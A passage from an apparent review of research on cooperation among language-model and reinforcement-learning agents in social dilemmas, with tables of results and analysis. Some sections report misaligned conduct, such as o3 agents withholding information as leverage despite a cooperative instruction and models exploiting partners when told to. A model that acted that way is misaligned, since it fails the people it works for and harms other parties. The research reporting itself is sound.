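| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger. Claude's matched Forgiver, which defects only when the partner has just exploited it. Gemini's came close to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. GPT-5's fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama's resembled a generous tit for tat that leaves some defections unpunished.

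Claude's strategy, Forgiver, offers cooperation again after every round of mutual defection, which a partner can exploit. A partner that always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3 points, as much as steady cooperation, while Forgiver averages half a point. If the game might end at any time, the defector does slightly better than a cooperator, because the 5 comes first. Pal and colleagues nevertheless found that Claude did best in 12 of 15 calculated tournaments among the five models' strategies, where it faced mostly strategies that were also willing to cooperate.

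Changing the incentives had little effect on some models. Claude's answers stayed the same when the prompt gave a 50% chance that the game would end after each round, although always defecting against Claude would then earn about 7.3 points on average and always cooperating only 6. Claude also gave the same answers when cooperating meant giving up 9 points to give the partner 10. In that version, Gemini opened by cooperating only 5 times in 50. When the models played one another for exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and the other four cooperated throughout.

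Without any added goal, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time only when the prompt was for a one-shot game. With that prompt, Gemini cooperated 8 times in 50 and Llama all 50 times. GPT-4o had cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot games. Part of the difference may be that Pal and colleagues told GPT-4o its reward was the points it received, whereas Li and Shirado left the goal uncertain, but the prompts differed in other ways too.

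The researchers then added a single sentence to the prompt for the repeated game. The next table gives each model's cooperative answers out of 250, adding up the five situations:

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 113 | 100 | 177 | 190 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
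| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 | 12 | 15 | 154 | 100 |
| "Think about winning" | 0 | 11 | 0 | 125 | 100 |
| "Play like a pro" | 155 | 117 | 105 | 167 | 100 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 200 | 240 | 226 | 200 | 191 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 200 | 248 | 203 | 201 | 199 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 250 | 202 | 250 | 230 | 204 |
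| "Be a saint" | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 199 |

These totals don't measure how often models cooperate in actual play. Two copies of a model that scored 100 would cooperate forever if they followed grim trigger, because they would never reach the situations in which they would defect.

All five models defected constantly when instructed to exploit, apart from a few cooperative opening moves by GPT-5 and Llama. Nothing else about the models changed, so this is strong evidence that the stated goal matters. For Claude, six words about maximising its own points had more effect than any change in the length of the game or the number of points given up by cooperating.

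But that result also complicates the objection, because constant defection is usually a poor way to maximise points in a long repeated game. Two copies of Claude with this instruction would each earn 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. The basic prompt had already defined the reward as total points, so the extra sentence hardly changed the goal, but it may have signalled that the situation was competitive. GPT-5 and Llama, given the same sentence, kept cooperating with cooperative partners, which serves the goal better. Constant defection does make sense for an agent told to outscore its partner, since a constant defector never finishes behind.

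The cooperative instructions differed mainly in whether the model still retaliated. With "be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated even after its partner had exploited it. When told to keep the other's welfare in mind, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama defected every time after being exploited. An owner who wants an agent to cooperate without being exploited would do better with the instruction about welfare, at least for those three models.

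Pal and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly the same every time, so 50 matching answers show that it responds consistently to one prompt, but not that it would respond the same way if the prompt were reworded. Models don't always follow a selfish instruction. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away half its tokens although its prompt told it to maximise its own earnings.

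### Agents trained on their own score

Agents that learn only from a numerical reward provide a cleaner test because they have no human writing to draw on. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of these agents in two simple video games.

In Gathering, agents earned 1 point for each apple they collected, and the apples grew back after a while. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a time. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself. Over 40 million steps of training, the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when hits removed the rival for longer, even though they had no anger to motivate an attack. They fired less when apples were plentiful.

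In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunted one prey. When either caught it, any wolf close enough shared in the reward. The wolves hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was larger, or when the area that counted as close enough was larger.

Agents rewarded for their own score therefore learned whichever behaviour raised that score in their environment, which was not always defection. The same objective led to more or less conflict depending on how fast apples grew.

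The learning method matters as well. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, each agent learned as if the other were just another part of the environment. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its score *V*(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ describes its own strategy and θ₂ the other agent's current one. A LOLA agent instead takes these steps:

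1. Predict how the other agent will adjust its strategy next, a change written Δθ₂.
2. Work out how that adjustment depends on its own strategy.
3. Improve *V*(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its score against the adjusted opponent.

Cooperation can be worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents with simple strategies learned tit for tat. Their cooperation fits the objection because it served their objective, which was still only their own reward. But they learned to cooperate only because their learning rule accounted for the other agent's response.

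As *COLA* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner that it can shape without having to adapt in turn. This assumption is wrong when both agents use LOLA. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions consistent, and *LOQA* (2024) describes several other attempts to improve on LOLA, including one that blends it with a more stable method.

### Training on moral rewards

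Another approach is to put cooperation into the reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this by further training a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent was either a program playing tit for tat or another language model in training.

The experiments used two kinds of moral reward. A utilitarian reward counts both players' points. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation earned a total of 6 points, one-sided defection 4 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating therefore adds 2 points to the total whatever the other player does, which makes it the dominant strategy under this reward. A deontological, or rule-based, reward penalises the agent for defecting against a partner who has cooperated, but gives it no reason to cooperate with a defector.

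The training could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other simple games with a payoff table like the prisoner's dilemma's. This is encouraging, but cooperating in these games is very different from cooperating in a negotiation or on a shared project. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long, and that the test games were so similar to the training game that it is hard to tell how far the model had learned a general principle. It also points out that the method rewards a model's choices and ignores the reasoning behind them.

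A moral reward can also make an agent easier to exploit. An agent that maximises the players' combined payoff will keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, because each cooperative move still raises the total. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) reports that earlier studies found ethical constraints increased both cooperation and vulnerability to selfish partners.

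### Agents told to help the group

In the experiments so far, the agent's gain conflicted with its partner's. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that conflict. The agents gave up nothing by helping, so helping should have been easier than cooperation in the strict sense.

Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. Together they held 100 pieces of information, and a public directory listed who held what. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. An agent could request any piece, and the sender kept a copy. Each completed task added $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submitted it. The prompt told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

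A simple program that requested everything it needed, sent everything the others requested and submitted each task promptly completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with it. To find out why models fell short, they also ran a version in which the system made all the requests and the agents only had to respond, and another in which the system answered every request for them. These are the results as percentages of the program's 204 tasks:

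| Model | Normal rules | Automatic requests | Automatic help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Two models reached less than 20% under the normal rules, apparently for different reasons. GPT-4.1 Mini did badly even when the system supplied everything it requested, so its low score seems to have come mainly from a lack of ability. o3 did almost perfectly under those conditions, which suggests that it could do the work but failed to help under the normal rules.

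o3's private notes support this explanation. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes that agents wrote before acting for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the rules called for bargaining. The notes may be rationalisations, but they match what the agents did.

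The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as uncooperative. Under the normal rules it answered 94.6% of requests, and its notes contained almost no mention of withholding. Its output fell by about two-thirds when the system began making requests automatically. If the problem were unwillingness to help, it should have done badly under the normal rules too. The many automatic requests may have confused it or distracted it from its own tasks.

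One remedy, paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still only about half of what was possible. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 63 and GPT-5 Mini's from 79 to 157. Hiding the other agents' revenue helped several models but reduced Claude's output by 15%, possibly because Claude had been using that information to coordinate.

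A cooperative objective in the prompt is therefore not enough. As defenders of the objection could argue, o3 may have been pursuing another objective picked up in training, and its strong response to payment fits that explanation. But if critics infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, their claim that behaviour follows from the objective can never be wrong. The objection is testable only when "objective" means something people set in advance, such as a reward or an instruction. In that sense, the objective has a large effect on cooperation, but the model's training and competence matter too.

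### Who chooses the objective

Optimists can accept most of this and still claim an advantage for machines, because people can choose and inspect a machine's objective but can't change a colleague's temperament. Pal and colleagues used one sentence to make four models cooperate in every situation. Tennant and colleagues suggest that their explicit moral rewards may be more transparent than the usual methods of training models to behave well.

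The reply is strongest for simple agents, because their reward function is a formula that anyone with access can read. People can also read a language model's prompt, but o3's prompt contained a request to cooperate, so reading it would not have warned an inspector how o3 would behave. Inspecting the objective therefore has to include watching what the agent does.

The other difficulty is that people who aren't seeking cooperation can also choose an agent's goal. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) used one method to build two opposite versions of GPT-4o. They calculated the best choices in a prisoner's dilemma, played in turns, for a purely selfish player and for a moral one, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then trained one version on each set of choices. They describe their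 method as deliberately simple, and a company could use it to produce whichever version it preferred.

Users can also choose bad goals. In experiments on delegation, some people gave machines goals that encouraged cheating on their behalf. None of the five models in Pal and colleagues' study resisted the instruction to exploit, although they might comply less if the victim were a real person losing real money.

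Competition can make a selfish objective tempting even to an owner who would prefer cooperation all round. Suppose a firm can deploy an agent that cooperates or one that always defects, and its agent will play ten rounds against a rival's. These are the totals if the rival's agent follows one of the strategies that Pal and colleagues found:

| Rival's strategy | Firm's points from cooperating | Firm's points from always defecting | Rival's points against the defector |
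|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates ("be a saint") | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Forgiver (Claude, no added sentence) | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Grim trigger (GPT-4o, no added sentence) | 30 | 14 | 9 |

The firm gains 20 points by exploiting the saint, breaks even against Forgiver and loses 16 points against grim trigger. A rival that can't control what other firms deploy therefore needs an agent that stops cooperating when its partner defects.

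## Robustness tests: unfamiliar partners, changed stakes and selection

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself, so a cooperative agent meets only cooperative partners. Self-play therefore cannot distinguish an agent that would stop cooperating with a defector from one that would continue. Many of language models' high scores come from self-play, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat an unfamiliar partner.

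The table below shows the average points per player for four strategies over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, one of the two copies defects by accident in the first round. Generous tit for tat is tit for tat that has a one-in-three chance of overlooking each defection.

| Strategy | Against a copy | Against constant defection | Against a copy, after one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
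| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Generous tit for tat | 30 | 6 | 28.5 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 11.5 |

An experimenter who saw only the first column could not tell these strategies apart. A proper test changes whatever the agent's cooperation may depend on, such as its partners, the payoffs, the wording of its instructions, the absence of mistakes, or the way people decide which agents to keep. Behaviour need not stay the same throughout, since people sensibly cooperate less when their partners keep changing.

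### Axelrod's tournaments and the cost of a mistake

Robert Axelrod's tournaments tested strategies against a wide range of partners. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played a 200-round prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs, against every other program and itself. Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first with an average of 504 points a game, compared with the 600 it would have scored through steady mutual cooperation. Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, and tit for tat won again.

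Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any single game, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won by reaching mutual cooperation with many different programs. But its success also depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod calculated that a more lenient rule, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered that rule in the second tournament, and it finished 24th because some of the new programs exploited its leniency.

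The programs in these tournaments never made a move by mistake. Suppose Anna and Ben both play tit for tat and Anna defects by accident. In the next round Ben copies her defection while Anna copies his cooperation, and in the round after that they swap moves. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In a very long game with rare mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of the time cooperating, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose every move by tossing a coin.

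Generous tit for tat fixes this by forgiving some defections. If each player overlooks a defection one time in three, an accidental defection leads to only two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. One in three is the most forgiveness that still deters deliberate defection. A player who defects once gains 2 points immediately, then loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates. Since the partner retaliates two-thirds of the time, the average loss equals the gain.

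In 1992, the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which strategies made mistakes and successful ones spread. Tit for tat helped cooperation get started among defectors, but generous tit for tat then replaced it. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity worked well among partners that had not adapted to mistakes, but that a "contrite" version of tit for tat did even better among partners that had. After defecting by accident, contrite tit for tat accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn, much like the simulated agents with a rule for guilt.

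Some strategies that Pal and colleagues found in language models would also have trouble with accidents. Two copies of GPT-4o playing grim trigger would never cooperate again after one slip. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which always retaliated when a partner exploited it, would take turns exploiting each other, as Anna and Ben do. These are only predictions, and games with mistakes could turn out differently.

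### Changing the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested five language models in 3,950 games of a "collective-risk" dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability the players know in advance.

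An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone gives that, each player finishes with 20. If nobody gives anything, each finishes with 40 unless the catastrophe strikes. At a 10% risk, giving nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average, so it is the better choice for the group. At a 90% risk it leaves only 4, and the group does better by meeting the target. The two options are equal at 50%.

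Six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The first three columns give the average contribution per player:

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Games reaching the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% |
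| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% |

All the models except Grok gave about an equal share at every risk level above zero. The 2008 experiment that introduced this game tested people. Half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%, so people responded strongly to the stakes.

All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk. Neither generosity nor caution can explain this, because nobody receives the money in the pool and there was nothing to guard against.

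Success rates alone would have been misleading. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's groups typically reached it by the seventh round and kept contributing. They lost 80% of what they could have earned, compared with 21% for Gemini's groups. Qwen gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the last. All of its failed groups would have succeeded if each player had repeated its previous move.

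Huynh and colleagues also varied the wording of their prompt, which normally called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. With neutral wording, the same four models still contributed at zero risk, when giving was pointless. Adding a sentence that told each player "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" had a much larger effect. Zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, although Grok still gave 36.7. But Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

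Some of the failures depended on details of phrasing. Grok's average contribution dropped from 35.1 units to 20.6 under one rewording that kept all the rules. When the researchers deleted two hints about an equal split, Qwen began to reach the target every time, but it gave so much that its expected earnings halved.

In a separate set of games, the researchers asked one player in each group whether it would earn more on average by giving 2 units every round and reaching the target or by giving nothing and missing it. The answers were not used in the game. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. At a 10% risk, these three models almost always said that giving nothing paid more, but the same players then contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at a 90% risk.

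Caution could explain this gap between answers and actions. A very cautious player might know that keeping the money pays more on average and still give 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything. The contributions at zero risk are better evidence of a fixed habit, because caution can't explain them.

### Changing the partners

In another 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five simple programs. In 500 of these games, the programs either always gave nothing, so the group could not reach the target, or always gave 4 units, so they reached it without the model's help after six rounds. The model's best reply in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so in any of these games.

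A model that doesn't know how its partners will behave may reasonably give something early on, but by late in the game nothing it gives can affect the result. At that point, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing, and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped completely. Qwen gave another 12.1 units per game alongside programs that gave nothing, and Grok gave another 16.2 alongside programs that had already met the target. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

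All the models except Grok responded to the type of partner, which accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in their contributions. The level of risk accounted for at most 5%.

The researchers also mixed the models with one another, and Qwen's tendency to give nothing in the last round often made these groups miss the target. If everyone has given 2 units a round, the pool holds 108 units after nine rounds and needs 2 more from each player. In that position, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Groups of six Geminis always reached the target, but groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

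At a 90% risk, such a failure lowers everyone's expected payoff by far more than the 2 units Qwen saves. The pool stops at 118, and each Gemini's expected payoff falls from 20 units to 2. Qwen keeps 22 units instead of 20 but has a 90% chance of losing them all, so its expected payoff falls to 2.2.

Five Claudes with one Qwen succeeded in all 30 games because the Claudes usually gave slightly more than their share. One Grok was enough to get five Qwens to the target in 25 of 30 games, at great expense to itself.

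Most of these models are the cheaper kind that companies might run in large numbers, and the Qwen and Grok versions don't reason before answering. More powerful models might weigh the risk better. Each condition had only ten games, all in English.

The 2024 Concordia contest tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners in less artificial situations (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Google's small Gemma 2 9B model. Teams could add memory, calculations and instructions, so the contest compared their designs, not the underlying models.

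The agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes, negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders, chose pubs with friends and played social dilemmas on a reality show. The organisers tested them on 14 new scenarios with partners the teams hadn't seen. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, to test whether they still cooperated with a few outsiders present. In others, the agent was the outsider and had to recognise and fit in with the group's customs.

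The average score was 0.426, between a theoretical minimum of 0 and maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Agents did worst where they had to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour, and each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned their designs to those scenarios. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was already small for its time, but the drop from practice to test illustrates why a designer's own results can't establish that an agent is reliable.

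### A resource that can run out

A group's survival can also depend on restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in quantity, up to that limit. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake.

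Many models of that period emptied the lake early. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku did so after a month in every run. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the lake for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7%. The prompts were written to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation, and even a selfish agent loses by emptying the lake so early.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. Agents did significantly better when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt stated the largest catch that each agent could take without shrinking the stock. The agents therefore didn't have to do the hardest calculation themselves, and their improvement fits the view that they lacked foresight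 more than goodwill.

Piatti and colleagues then tested whether a group's cooperative norms would survive a selfish newcomer. Four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 tons to about 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer began with a large catch but reduced it after the others talked to it. The group could therefore sometimes teach a newcomer its norms, but not reliably.

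Researchers have since made the test harder. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversations and the calculation hint. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, whereas all the agents in GovSim have equal rights.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested another successor, in which the agents write their own laws, with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 fish per round to survive. After fishing, the agents could propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote. When there was enough fish for everyone, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5% without laws and 75.0% with them, although the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the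 lake's capacity shrank until it could not feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents often drafted laws that would have expelled one member to save the rest, then voted them down. In a controlled comparison, Rehm presented the same law with small changes. When the preview named the agent who would have to leave, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were. Agents voted this way even when they could see the full program, so their choices depended heavily on how the law was presented. It is debatable whether expelling a member counts as cooperation, but such agents are neither reliably cooperative nor reliably uncooperative.

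### Which agents get copied

People who run many agents will tend to keep those that earn more and drop those that earn less. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection using the payoffs from their mixed groups. Agents tended to copy others that earned more, as in the simulations of guilt.

With a population of six, all in the same group, selection favoured Qwen. Everyone in a group shares the same pool and the same catastrophe, so whoever gives less ends up ahead. At a 90% risk, the populations that selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model had been picked at random.

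With a population of 30, playing in randomly drawn groups of six, Gemini took over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk. The measured payoffs show why. In groups of one Qwen and five Geminis at 90% risk, Qwen averaged 9.5 units and each Gemini 9.2. If those six are the whole population, Qwen does better. If there are 24 more Geminis, each Gemini shares a group with Qwen only 5 times in 29 and earns 20 units the rest of the time, for an average of about 18. Qwen still averages 9.5, because every group it plays in has one Qwen and five Geminis.

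It took only seven agents to change the winner at a 90% risk and eight at 50%. At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations. The results also depended on which models competed and how strongly agents favoured high earners when copying.

A company that ranks agents against their own teammates may reward free-riding, even when it hurts the team. Comparing teams instead could discourage it. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved to produce defection when they were selected for individual success, but kept producing cooperation when they were selected for group success. Contracts and mediators can also change which behaviour selection favours.

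Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested selection with agents that passed on advice. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, the donor could give any part of its resources to the recipient, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so cooperation had to depend on reputation. The donor could see what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before, and so on, up to three steps back.

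Vallinder and Hughes ran an experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. The six richest agents in each generation survived into the next, where six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. In some runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose and then fell sharply.

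In the three successful Claude runs, agents in the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources. In the two that failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may die out if a society of agents starts below some minimum level of generosity. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same model under the same rules can produce very different outcomes.

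The option of paying to punish others helped the Claude agents, who hardly ever used it. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection may not explain all of these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have moved towards its own default whenever it rewrote a strategy, regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a condition without selection to separate the two explanations. Every society in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment consisted of a single model, so even the successful Claude runs are a form of self-play. They show that cooperation can last for generations, but they do not test whether it would survive the arrival of a different model.

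### When habit is an advantage

The steady contributions in the collective-risk game look more like habit than judgement. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a "default", without claiming to know what caused it. But not every model gave out of blind habit, since Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna largely stopped once giving was pointless.

Habit can be better than judgement when a group has to settle on one of several reasonable outcomes. At a 90% risk, a player should give 20 units if it expects everyone else to do so, but nothing if it expects the others to give nothing, because one player can't save the group. Careful calculation doesn't tell the player what the others will do. An agent that gives 2 units every round is easy for its partners to predict, and a group of six such agents always succeeds. Groups of people adjusted to the risk but still failed half the time at 90%.

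The same fixed cooperation wasted 45% of what Gemini's groups could have earned when the risk was 10%. It is most useful when the stakes stay high and the partners are known, so someone has to notice when either changes. Consistency also helps only if the habit is the right one, since Qwen skipped the last payment just as regularly.

Even cooperative agents need to leave a margin for other agents' failures. Gemini agents contributed exactly equal shares, which left no margin, while Claude agents each gave about one unit more, so their groups could make up for one Qwen agent's shortfall. Generous tit for tat involves a similar trade-off. Over ten rounds, it earns 3 points less than tit for tat against a constant defector, but 3.5 points more when each strategy plays a copy of itself and one player defects once by accident.

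## Experiments on enforcement: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

People pay unfamiliar online shops in advance, usually knowing nothing about the seller's character, because bad reviews, refunds and courts discourage cheating. Similar rules might make AI agents reliable, including agents that would otherwise defect. A cooperation mechanism is a rule added to a game to make cooperation the better choice for self-interested players, so designers don't have to give their agents a generous objective.

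*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared four of these mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts.

### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

Repetition works through retaliation. If Anna and Ben are likely enough to meet again, a player who betrays the other loses more in later rounds than they gain at once.

Reputation extends this to players who keep changing partners. Ben may never meet Anna again after she cheats him, but her next partner can look up what she did and defect against her. But if the record shows only past moves, and Carla defects against Anna because of Anna's record, Carla's next partner can't distinguish that defection from cheating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explains that some models of reputation therefore also take into account the other player's standing.

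A mediator is a third party that makes the move for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. With the standard payoffs (Anna's first), the game becomes:

| | Ben delegates | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|---|
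| **Anna delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Anna cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never earns Anna less than her other options. If Ben delegates, she gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for Ben. Two selfish players can therefore delegate without trusting each other. This depends on the mediator defecting for a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, Anna could defect and get 5, and delegating would be no safer for Ben than cooperating.

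A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between the players. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 3 points:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Anna defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns Anna 3 points whatever Ben does, while defecting earns her 2 or 1, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. The payment has to be more than 2 points, which is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything.

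Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players. For repetition and reputation, this holds as long as further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, since players can defect in every round, refuse to delegate or refuse to sign. The proof therefore doesn't show which mechanism would work best with real agents.

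### What happened when language models used them

The experiment covered four dilemmas. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 in place of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The second was a public goods game for three players. The third was a small version of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players keep undercutting each other. The fourth was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.

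Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models. Every combination of models played each game three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. For reputation, the researchers tried a basic record of each partner's games and a fuller one that added the games of that partner's earlier partners. The agents came up with the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to use the winner.

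The table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, basic record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
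| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediators | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

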